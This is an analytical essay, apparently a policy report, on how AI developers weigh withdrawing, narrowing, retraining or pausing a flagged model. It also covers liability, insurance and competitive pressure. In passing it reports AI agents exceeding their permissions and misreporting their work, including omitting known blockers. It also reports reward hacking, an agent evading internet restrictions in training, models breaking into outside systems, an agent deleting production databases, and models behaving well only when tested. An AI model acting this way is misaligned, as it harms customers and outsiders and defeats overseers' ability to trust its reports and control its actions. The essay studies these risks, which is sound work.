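Future releases will probably take longer too. OpenAI's November account of how it manages risk describes new requirements, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use) and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI accepts that this slows releases. Earlier checks could recover some of the lost time. A fault found halfway through training may mean repeating a few days of work, whereas GPT-6.1's faults became a reason to cancel it only weeks before launch.

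### Whether the wait bought safety

OpenAI published a comparison of GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much GPT-6.2 improved on the model OpenAI had shelved. It does let us compare the faults.

| Behaviour | GPT-6.1 Astra compared with its predecessor | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within scope | Worse | Similar on most alignment tests, particularly for agentic work |
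| Reporting its work | More deceptive about what it had done | More likely to omit known obstacles |

OpenAI probably reversed the decline in scope authorization, since GPT-6.1 was worse than GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 is about as good as Astra. This assumes that the alignment tests in the second comparison cover the same behaviour as the unnamed tests that GPT-6.1 failed. A recovery would benefit customers who leave agents running for hours.

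The reporting fault seems only partly fixed, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card has a separate section on "Blocker Deception". Omitting known obstacles may be milder than GPT-6.1's behaviour, since leaving something out is not always as bad as making a false claim, but the result for a customer can be the same. If an agent can't open one region's figures and delivers a sales total without mentioning the gap, the customer will use the wrong number as confidently as if the agent had invented the missing figures.

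An omission is also harder to notice than a false claim. A customer can check an agent's claim that it ran a test by looking for the results, but needs a reason to suspect a problem before looking for one the agent never mentioned.

Mowshowitz sees the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge harder as models improve. He has a point, because GPT-6.2 Astra's greater evaluation awareness makes equal scores weaker evidence of equal behaviour. It is also the first model OpenAI has released at its High level for AI self-improvement, and each serious act may do more harm because the model is more capable. But similar scores are still much better than the decline that stopped GPT-6.1.

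OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models had also become easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their rules) during this work, and made their refusals stricter. The retraining may not have caused the problem, but it is a reason to repeat every safety test after a fix, including tests the model passed before.

Outside evidence is more favourable. The security company Gray Swan tested leading models for reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate in the comparison. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each did it 4.1% of the time, Grok 4.7 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

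Reward hacking resembles GPT-6.1's faults, because a model that fakes success breaks the rules and misreports its work. The result therefore suggests that GPT-6.2 is well behaved by industry standards. The test doesn't cover an agent that finishes the job honestly but uses a service without permission. A model that recognises tests may also do better on this one than it would at work.

On balance, the fifty-day wait was worth it compared with releasing GPT-6.1 Astra as it stood. OpenAI gave up perhaps $1 billion in revenue at most and avoided selling agents that were more likely to exceed their permissions. The wait also undid most of the model's decline in safety. Compared with leaving GPT-6 Astra on sale, customers got a cheaper and more capable model that behaved no better and reported its problems less reliably.

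### Withdrawal after launch

In June 2026, a US government order forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released days earlier. Fable stayed off sale for about 18 days. The case is evidence of what a withdrawal costs, but not of how a developer responds to a dangerous propensity, because the withdrawal was the result of a government order over concerns about misuse.

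According to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reportedly found that they could get Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and took the finding to the White House. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using the two models. Anthropic took both offline on Friday 12 June, presumably because it had no quick way to check its users' nationality.

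Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and argued that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the capability as normal for any model built to write secure code. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, pointed out that defenders as well as attackers lose the model, and that the usual response to a jailbreak is to tell the model's developer and let it fix the problem.

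The US Department of War gave the clearest customer reaction on record, announcing that it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. The withdrawal of Fable explains little of that loss, because the department had begun the move after a quarrel with Anthropic in March over military uses of Claude. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, thought foreign customers might move towards AI from their own countries, and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions to a similar order.

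An estimate in the billions is probably too high for the 18-day suspension. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or about $2.3 billion per 18 days on average. If a tenth of that depended on having the new models, the suspension cost about $230 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter, so a loss of this size would not be noticeable in the published totals.

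The suspension was cheap partly because it came early. Few businesses could have rebuilt their agents around Fable within days, and customers still had the older Claude models. If the order had come six months later, many more customers would have had to change their software, and some would have learned not to rely on one supplier. The cost of withdrawal grows as customers depend more on a model, so a developer that discovers a fault soon after launch has a financial reason to act at once.

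Investors seem to have forgiven the episode. Anthropic was worth nearly $1 trillion in June and passed $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November. Investors might have been less forgiving if the model had deceived its users, because deception would have been harder to blame on someone else than an unpopular government order.

### Pausing training

Developers can also stop before there is a finished model to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026, for several reasons.

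| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | To strengthen safeguards after the Hugging Face breach |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Weeks; it had resumed by 17 November | An agent got around internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot |
| Anthropic | Some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training | Its models had broken into outside systems |
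| Anthropic | The initial training of a new, advanced model | More than a month | To protect its technology better against theft |

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. Meta delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. Mark Zuckerberg cited that delay in September when he implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown.

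A training pause costs almost nothing in sales at first, because the next model isn't on sale yet. The company loses sales months later if the launch slips. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and using the percentages applied to OpenAI above, a month's delay would cost about $700 million. The loss would be larger if revenue kept growing before the launch, and smaller if the company made up the time. In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that it needs more capable models to attract customers, and that stronger safeguards can delay those models.

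Managers may find a pause easier to accept than a withdrawal, even when the two cost the same, because the cost of a pause comes late. A pause also comes before the company has promised a launch date or customers have planned around one. But it rests on less evidence, since nobody can fully test a model still in training. The developer may therefore pause work on a model that would have been harmless.

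OpenAI changed the conditions that had allowed the incident, then resumed training. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside virtual machines that separate the model's work from the underlying computer. It also cuts the whole cluster off from outside networks. Teams of its strongest models try to break out so that the company can find weaknesses before a model in training does.

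These measures contain a model without changing its tendency to overstep, so they protect outsiders during training but not customers after release. Training only on copies of websites could also make an agent worse at using real ones, which change without warning. OpenAI would then have to either do more of the training for live web use after a model has passed its first safety checks or sell a less reliable browser agent.

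## Comparing the options in a worked example

The best response to a flagged model depends on how far ahead the developer looks and how much of the harm it has to pay for. The example below shows both effects. The company and all its numbers are invented.

### An invented developer

Customers would run the developer's new model unattended 100 million times a quarter, which would add $625 million to the developer's margin, or $6.25 a run. The model commits one serious unauthorised act per million runs, and the average act costs people outside the company $5 million. Full release would therefore cause 100 acts and $500 million of expected harm a quarter, or $5 a run. The predecessor can't do these jobs, so withdrawing the new model would add no margin and cause no harm.

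The developer could narrow the release by cutting the longest runs and the riskiest tools, which would keep $250 million of the margin and cause a tenth of the harm. Or it could retrain the model, which would cost $100 million and take 60 of the first 90 days. (OpenAI took 50 days to replace GPT-6.1 Astra.) The retrained model would earn the full margin and cause a fifth of the original harm.

| Option ($ million) | Margin, first quarter | Harm to others, first quarter | Retraining cost | Net, first quarter | Net, first year |
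|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 625 | 500 | 0 | 125 | 500 |
| Narrowing | 250 | 50 | 0 | 200 | 800 |
| Retraining, with the model off sale | 208 | 33 | 100 | 75 | 1,650 |
| Withdrawal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrowing while retraining | 375 | 67 | 100 | 208 | 1,783 |

If the developer keeps the model off sale while retraining it, it can sell the model for only 30 days of the first quarter. It earns a third of $625 million, and subtracting a third of $100 million in harm and the cost of retraining leaves $75 million. After that, the retrained model nets $525 million a quarter, so the total for the year is 75 + 3 × 525, or $1,650 million. For full release and narrowing, the year's total is four times the first-quarter figure.

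Narrowing is the better option over the quarter, but over the full year retraining comes out ahead by a factor of two. A manager with quarterly targets would therefore choose differently from one planning for the year, even if they agreed on every number.

The developer does better still by selling the narrowed model during the 60 days of retraining, which brings in two thirds of a narrowed quarter, or $133 million. The retrained model then nets $175 million in the remaining 30 days, and subtracting the $100 million cost of retraining leaves about $208 million. This plan is slightly ahead of narrowing alone by the end of the first quarter, and $983 million ahead after a year.

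### When the developer pays for a tenth of the harm

The table above subtracts all the harm, whoever suffers it, but a company that looks only at its own accounts subtracts just what it expects to pay. Suppose this is a tenth of the total harm.

| Option ($ million) | Developer's net, first quarter | Developer's net, first year |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 575 | 2,300 |
| Narrowing | 245 | 980 |
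| Retraining, with the model off sale | 105 | 1,950 |
| Withdrawal | 0 | 0 |
| Narrowing while retraining | 268 | 2,113 |
| Full release while retraining | 488 | 2,333 |

Lifting the restrictions without fixing the model now leaves the developer $330 million a quarter better off than narrowing does. Other people lose an extra $405 million, so the net loss is $75 million.

The developer also has almost no reason left to retrain. The retrained model earns $615 million a quarter and the unfixed one $575 million. At an extra $40 million a quarter, the developer needs two and a half quarters (225 days) of sales to recover the $100 million spent on retraining. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's newest model for only 75 days. If the fixed model were replaced that quickly, it would earn back about $33 million of the $100 million, though the fix would be worth more if it carried over to the next model.

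Narrowing becomes more profitable for the developer than full release only if the developer has to pay for at least 83% of the harm. If it pays for 25%, retraining recovers its cost in one quarter of sales. Moderate liability could therefore give a developer enough reason to fix a model but not to restrict it in the meantime. If the developer pays for only 10% of the harm, its most profitable plan for the year is to sell all the features immediately and retrain in the background, which exposes other people to the full harm for 60 days.

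*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a company sells a language model to competing businesses that bear the cost of its mistakes. The businesses will pay more for a safer model, but bargaining gives the seller only part of the value that its safety work creates, so it may invest too little. The paper deals with small, frequent errors and leaves out catastrophes. The incentive to prevent externalities, which are costs that fall on outsiders, should be weaker still, because a stranger whose server an agent breaks into isn't bargaining with the seller at all.

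Some developers have a legal duty to consider outsiders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. In the example, directors would prefer narrowing to full release only if they counted each dollar of harm the company doesn't pay for as at least about 81 cents of its own money. The duty to balance interests doesn't specify how much weight to give that harm. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

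### Who pays for an agent's damage

The one-tenth share is a guess. The real share includes court awards, settlements and sales lost after a scandal, and it will vary widely from case to case. There is some reason to expect it to be low, because contracts can limit liability and harm can be hard to prove.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit its liability to a business customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months. The limit applies to negligence, as far as the law allows, and the terms also exclude lost profits and lost data. A customer that spends $100,000 a year and loses $5 million could recover at most 2% of the loss. Anthropic also promises to cover customers against third parties' intellectual property claims without that limit, but this wouldn't help a business whose agent deleted a client's records.

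Those terms don't bind strangers, who can sue the developer directly but have to show what went wrong and who was responsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice, partly because companies don't publish everything about how they manage risk. Responsibility may also be divided among the model's developer, the firm that built the application, the business that deployed it and the user. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that negligence may be difficult to prove because an agent can cause harm in ways that are hard to foresee.

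That defence is weaker for a flagged model, because the developer's own tests predicted the problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, so the unpredictability of a particular agent is no excuse. The paper discusses organisations that deploy agents, and argues that they already know, or ought to know, about such harm from published incidents. The same reasoning should apply more strongly to a company that has measured the fault. It would also mean that a developer can't protect itself by declining to test.

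In negligence cases, courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. In the example, narrowing costs the developer $375 million in margin a quarter and prevents $450 million of harm a quarter. Retraining costs $100 million once, plus any sales lost during the work, and prevents $400 million of harm a quarter. A court that accepted these figures could fault the developer for taking neither precaution.

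Some agents start teams of other agents that act without asking the user to confirm each step. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that users' failure to step in shouldn't relieve the developer of liability if the product's design keeps them from seeing what these agents do. An approval step might therefore reduce legal risk as well as harm, if users can understand what they are approving.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two other routes that legal scholars have proposed. Under product liability, a developer may owe damages for a defective design. Under unjust enrichment, a court may order a company to give up profits it made unfairly at others' expense. Unjust enrichment could work well where victims struggle to prove their losses. If a court took back the extra $375 million that full release earns over narrowing, the developer would net $200 million a quarter from full release and $245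 million from narrowing, even if victims recovered little. But courts have no established doctrine for the failures of autonomous agents, so a developer can't use past judgments to forecast what it would owe.

### What insurance changes

The victim's insurer often pays first. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, observes that ordinary cyber policies cover unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program. A business in Hugging Face's position may therefore be able to claim for repairs and lost trade. The company that developed or ran the agent is less likely to be covered, because its own cyber policy may not extend to an attack on someone else, and its errors and omissions policy generally applies only if someone accuses it of a wrongful act.

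When an agent harms its own user, the loss can fall outside both kinds of cover. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases of a company called PocketOS, and their backups, in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) uses the case to show that cyber policies are usually written for intrusions, whereas this agent had valid credentials. A standard policy becomes less likely to cover the loss as a customer lets its agents do more.

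Developers can buy some insurance of their own, but not nearly enough. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, gives $50 million as the highest limit on a Munich Re policy for errors by AI models. That would pay for ten of the 100 serious acts that the invented developer expects each quarter. Insurers that specialise in AI estimate the largest companies' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers have a commercial interest in high estimates, but developers also describe a shortage of cover. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

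When insurance doesn't cover everything a developer owes, the developer has to pay the rest. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance didn't fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That case didn't involve agents, but it shows that the developer's share can be large when claimants are organised and losses are easy to trace.

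For now, some insurers are excluding AI risks while others are starting to cover them. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Verisk, which writes standard insurance policy forms, is considering a further exclusion for agents. But Cowbell plans to sell smaller US businesses a policy from January 2027 that covers agents exceeding their authority or acting without a required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

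Insurance spreads a loss without reducing it, but it can improve the developer's decision if the premium depends on how the model behaves. Insurers often test an AI system in simulation before they cover it. If retraining cuts the covered harm by 80%, the premium should fall by a similar proportion, and the developer would benefit immediately instead of waiting for lawsuits that may never come. This only works if the model can't recognise that it is being tested, and such tests are hard to build.

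### Changing the assumptions

Narrowing's lead in the first quarter is fragile. If full release causes harm *h* a quarter, in millions of dollars, the two options tie when

625 − *h* = 250 − 0.1*h*

which gives *h* ≈ 417. The example puts the harm at 500, so if that estimate is more than 20% too high, full release is the better choice for the quarter. Real estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

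| Harm from full release, per quarter ($ million) | Net value of full release | Net value of narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 575 | 245 |
| 500 | 125 | 200 |
| 5,000 | −4,375 | −250 |
| Average, if all three are equally likely | −1,225 | 65 |

Narrowing unnecessarily loses the developer $330 million, while fully releasing a model that is ten times as harmful as expected leaves a net result $4.1 billion worse than narrowing. Uncertainty therefore favours narrowing even when the middle estimate is close to the break-even point. Above $2.5 billion of harm a quarter, even the narrowed model does more damage than it earns, and withdrawal is better than narrowing or full release.

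Over a year, the case for narrowing while retraining is much more robust to errors in the harm estimate. That plan beats full release as long as full release would cause more than about $107 million of harm a quarter, roughly a fifth of the figure in the example.

Margin also leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. If they gain more than 20 cents for every dollar of margin, full release beats narrowing in the first quarter after all. Over a year, the gain would have to exceed five dollars per dollar of margin for full release to beat narrowing while retraining. Customers also lose something when their agents stop working, which is another reason to treat narrowing as temporary.

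If the developer narrows the release and spends $100 million on retraining that fails to fix the fault, it can leave the restrictions in place and finish the year with $700 million, compared with $800 million from narrowing alone. The possible gain is much larger than this loss, so the attempt is worth making if it has more than about a 9% chance of success. A developer that pays for only a tenth of the harm, and would otherwise sell the unfixed model in full, needs a 75% chance for the attempt to pay off, so it would turn down many attempts that are worth making.

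An undetected failure is worse. Suppose the model has learned to behave well only during tests, and the developer restores every feature after 60 days. The year's total falls to $450 million, well below what narrowing alone would have produced. Even then, the attempt is worth making if the chance of real success is above 26%. A developer could avoid most of the loss by first restoring features to a small, closely monitored group.

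Restricting features may drive some customers away for good. When all the harm counts, selling the full model while retraining it nets $1,733 million over the year, only $50 million less than narrowing it while retraining. If 60 days of restrictions drove away customers who would have brought in more than $50 million of later margin, the developer would do better to leave the features on. Part of that margin would go to a rival that does the same work, so the overall loss would be smaller than the developer's. Departures on this scale could change whether the developer should narrow the model, but they are much too small to change whether it should retrain.

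### A catastrophe inside the average

An average of $5 million per act can result from very different risks. Suppose the 100 acts per quarter cost only $1 million each, but there is also a 1 in 250 chance each quarter of a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected quarterly harm is still $500 million, with $100 million from ordinary acts and $400 million from the catastrophe.

The developer has a 98% chance of getting through the first year without a catastrophe. It would then see that full release netted $525 million a quarter, compared with $240 million for narrowing, and might conclude that its safety team had exaggerated the risk. But it can't tell from a year of sales whether the quarterly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 250 or 1 in 100. At 1 in 100, full release has an expected net value of −$475 million a quarter.

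A developer's share of the harm also shrinks as the harm grows, because a company can't pay more than it has. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A company with the same reserves could in principle pay for a $100 billion catastrophe. A $1 trillion catastrophe that was a tenth as likely would cause the same expected harm, but those reserves would cover only 13% of the damage.

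Insurers have a similar problem when one fault affects many customers. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 linked claims caused by one AI provider's error. A flagged model has the same propensity for every customer who uses it, so its failures could easily be linked.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours a special rule for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. Liability would be strict (victims wouldn't have to prove fault), exclusive (only the developer would be liable) and capped. Many countries treat nuclear accidents this way. The developer would pay for much more of the harm up to the cap but nothing above it, so other people would still bear some of the largest risks.

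### A fixed limit or a price

The worked example treats harm as a monetary cost, so the developer may cause any amount of it as long as the gains are larger. Some people object that no amount of revenue can justify severe harm to outsiders. Full release in the first table has a positive net value, but the developer collects $625 million while other people, who never agreed to this, lose $500 million. The surplus doesn't compensate them unless somebody pays it to them, which is impossible for anyone who dies.

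The objection also concerns who does the calculation. A developer with a launch date has an incentive to choose a low estimate of harm, and when estimates vary by a factor of a hundred, it can usually find one that permits the launch. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers the argument that the benefits of agents far outweigh even large risks. It replies that developers can't credibly claim to forecast the benefits accurately while insisting that the harms are unpredictable.

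Defenders of the comparison answer that every limit on risk implies a price. A limit of zero would rule out the predecessor and every other agent on the market, so somebody has to choose a higher one. Suppose a regulator allows at most a 1 in 500 (0.2%) chance per year of the $100 billion catastrophe, and that narrowing and retraining reduce this risk by the same proportions as other harm. The chance is 1.6% for full release, 0.32% for the retrained model and 0.16% for the narrowed one, so only the narrowed model meets the limit, even though the retrained model did so well over the year.

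If the developer responds by selling the narrowed model, it gives up $375 million of margin a quarter to prevent $10 million of ordinary harm and lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points. That trade is worthwhile only if avoiding the catastrophe is worth more than $900 billion, about nine times the damage it would do. Supporters of the limit may accept that value judgment, especially if many of the victims would die. Retraining the model and keeping a few restrictions could meet the limit at a much lower cost.

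It seems reasonable to use both methods, first ruling out any option with too high a chance of catastrophe and then comparing the net values of the rest. Someone other than the managers responsible for the launch should set the limit, and an outsider should be able to check it. Nobody can confirm a 1 in 500 chance from a few months of sales, but a maximum run length or a ban on unapproved payments is easy to verify.

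## How competition favours narrowing over a fix

Even if everyone at a developer agrees on how much risk to accept, the company still faces rivals that may release a better model within weeks. If it waits for a fix, it may lose customers and upset investors, whereas a narrowed release lets it launch on time.

### Rivals, customers and prices

Between early September and 17 November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google put six leading models on general sale, about one every two weeks: Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Argon and Fable 5.2 both went on sale during the 50 days OpenAI took to replace GPT-6.1 Astra.

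In a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic described a continuous, overlapping series of releases as a natural part of staying at the frontier, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. The company also wrote that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore revenue. If releases overlap, the next model is already in development when the current one fails a test, so retraining the current model takes computing power and staff away from its successor.

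Anthropic reported in its public filing in October that more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The figure shows how fast customers move to new models, but not how much less they would have spent without them. If Anthropic had released nothing for six months and every customer had stayed on the old models, the share would have been zero with no loss of revenue.

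The same pace leaves less time for safety work. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. TechCentral.ie reports that the company also acknowledges its safety measures could let less cautious rivals improve their models faster.

Customers who pay by use can cut their spending without cancelling. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic expects these customers to keep supplying most of its revenue. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025, according to Dagens PS, though no customer supplied more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026.

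PitchBook argued in June that customers are harder to lose than this suggests. Many companies have built Claude Code into their compliance procedures and the automated systems that test and release their software, and a better model from a competitor doesn't undo that work. PitchBook expected a lead on benchmarks to halve in six to 12 months, but switching costs to last longer. Both views can be right, because a company that sells a coding tool can send its requests to another model within a day, while a bank that has built its approval process around Claude Code can't. The main risk for a developer that delays a model is therefore losing API customers whose software already works with several models.

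Open models, which anyone can download and modify, add to the pressure. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. A 50-day delay would use up about 40% of that lead. On Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different models, open models processed more than half of all text in August, up from 13% in April. But Anthropic still collected nearly two thirds of the money spent there, so the usage that went to open models was mostly low-revenue work.

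A delay also means launching when prices are lower. Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. At that rate, it falls by about 23% every 50 days. A developer can charge more than the market price for a new frontier model while it has no equal, but each week of delay shortens that period.

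### Computing bills

Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes whatever happens to its business. HeadTopics' *Anthropic Launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 AI Models* gives a total close to $900 billion. The larger figure probably includes planned contracts and those Anthropic can cancel, which TechCentral.ie says would nearly double the smaller one. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, or 55% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

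These bills are the same whether the developer sells a flagged model, narrows it or withdraws it, so by themselves they shouldn't affect the choice. But they make lost sales more costly if the freed capacity sits idle. In the middle case for Anthropic, withholding agentic features for a quarter would then cost about $2.3 billion instead of $1.4 billion, because the company would save only the cloud fees.

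Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and HeadTopics reports an operating loss of $567 million in the third. An extra $2.3 billion would have made that loss about five times as large. The company could easily have paid for it, since $2.3 billion is less than 2% of the cash and short-term investments it held in June, so the pressure comes from how the loss would look to investors.

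### The November listing

Anthropic first offered its shares at $70 to $78 and then raised the price to $83. On 19 November they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available. The public sale brought in $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and a private placement added $26 billion.

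None of this shows how investors judge safety decisions. Anthropic had not recently withheld a model and had released Fable 5.2 shortly before the listing. The National attributes the fall from the opening price to wider caution about AI shares.

Two earlier events offer a little more evidence of how investors might react. AI shares fell sharply after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September. Expectations of Anthropic's value also fell, from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion, after its quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45%. Investors evidently care about growth, so they would probably dislike a long delay. But one company holding back one faulty model is very different from a call for a whole industry to slow down, and investors might even welcome holding the model back if it prevented a scandal.

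Anthropic's other shareholders can't vote to force a launch, because the founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to thezvi. The share price can still influence the founders, because the company may need to raise more money and its staff own shares. At the first day's closing price, counting all the shares that could eventually exist, a 1% fall would cost shareholders $17.5 billion on paper. That is more than 12 times the middle estimate of the cost of withholding agentic features for a quarter.

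The timing in 2027 could make this worse. Insiders usually have to wait before selling shares in a newly listed company, and Anthropic's will be able to sell theirs in stages around its first earnings reports. A manager who delayed a model just before one of those dates might lower the price at which colleagues could first sell.

### What the companies have promised

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous models, and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. With leading models arriving every two weeks, few developers will have such a lead for long, so the new policy would seldom require a pause.

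The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also refers to rivals, saying that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are useful, especially the announcement, but they apply to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's leaders already have more freedom when the only problem with a model is how it behaves.

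On 12 September, Amodei called on the leading AI companies to improve their most advanced models more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Ten days later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which Reuters described as an answer to the success of GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic said in its launch announcement that its call to slow down applied to models that could fully automate AI research, which it expects developers to be able to train soon. It considers today's safety measures inadequate for those models and wants governments to do more. It argued that Opus 5.5 was not such a model. This position is consistent, and nobody has shown otherwise, but it also means that the whole cost of slowing down would come later. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. On that reading,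 Anthropic most needs to build the same models it wants the industry to approach slowly.

Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company without waiting for others, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. There is an economic reason for this. Suppose a month's delay costs a developer $700 million if it waits alone, mostly because customers move to a rival, but $100 million if all its rivals wait too. If the delay would reduce expected losses from an incident by $300 million, the developer should wait only if its rivals do. If every developer were in this position, they would all launch, even though they would all prefer to wait together.

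On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace both the training and the deployment of its models for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said. This promise is stronger than the February policy because he didn't make it conditional on what rivals do. It is also harder to check, because he didn't specify what evidence would make the company confident.

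### Why narrowing is the easy compromise

A company that narrows a release keeps its launch date. Customers still get the new model's writing, reasoning and coding advice, and the company can announce a new product before an earnings report or a share sale. Anthropic's head of research product management, Dianne Penn, said at the launch of Fable 5.2 that "Pacing is not like pausing", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. She meant that Anthropic had tested the models for longer and in more ways. The extra testing is a sensible response to a safety concern, but the launch also shows how a company can promise caution and still release a model just before its listing.

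Narrowing also settles an argument inside the company. The sales team gets a model to sell, and the safety team gets the riskiest tools switched off. Neither has to prove the other wrong about how often the model will overstep, which could take months. The compromise is reasonable at the time, but it leaves nobody with an urgent reason to finish the retraining.

The hypothetical developer in the previous section has less reason to hurry a fix if it can sell a narrowed model in the meantime. It loses about $6.9 million of margin a day while its model is off sale, but $4.2 million if it sells the narrowed version, so the reward for finishing the fix a day earlier falls by about 40%. Income from the narrowed model helps pay for retraining but also makes it easier to postpone. And because the developer pays for only part of the harm, it can recover the remaining $4.2 million a day by lifting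 the restriction without fixing the model.

Journalists and regulators can also check a restriction much more easily than a fix. A company under public criticism therefore gets more immediate credit for switching off a tool than for months of training.

Finally, a company can lift a restriction with little publicity. Raising the longest unattended run from two hours to four, and later to eight, means changing a setting. A new model normally comes with a system card, but a changed setting may get only a line in the product notes. The known cases don't show companies doing this secretly. Anthropic announced each expansion of access to its Mythos models, and Google announced Argon's general release. But those restrictions were well known, so customers were waiting for news of them. Few people would notice a change to a time limit that the company had never explained.

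### Whether a fix can pay for itself

The opposing view is that competition should reward a fix, because businesses want agents that stay within their permissions. Anthropic told investors that it believes the market will reward reliable and safe systems, though it also said its safety work takes a lot of resources and has an uncertain return.

A better-behaved model could save customers a lot of money. The hypothetical coding task described earlier costs about $3.00 in tokens. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends five minutes checking the result, the check costs $8.33, nearly three times as much as the agent. If a better-behaved model let the engineer check only one job in five, the average cost of checking would fall to $1.67, saving the customer $6.67 a job. The customer could pay twice the price for such a model and still be better off.

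A developer of Anthropic's size would need only a fraction of that. If agents bring in $8.5 billion a quarter and half of it is margin, the margin is $4.25 billion. The six-week retraining attempt priced earlier costs about $100 million in computing and staff, which the developer would recover if the fix raised that margin by 2.4% for one quarter. But the attempt also costs $650 million in delay, so recovering both would take a gain of about 18% for one quarter, or 9% for two.

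Customers' demand for reliable agents could easily cover the cost of retraining, but it would have to be strong to make up for the revenue lost by delaying the launch. Even a developer that expects this demand therefore has a reason to launch before fixing the model.

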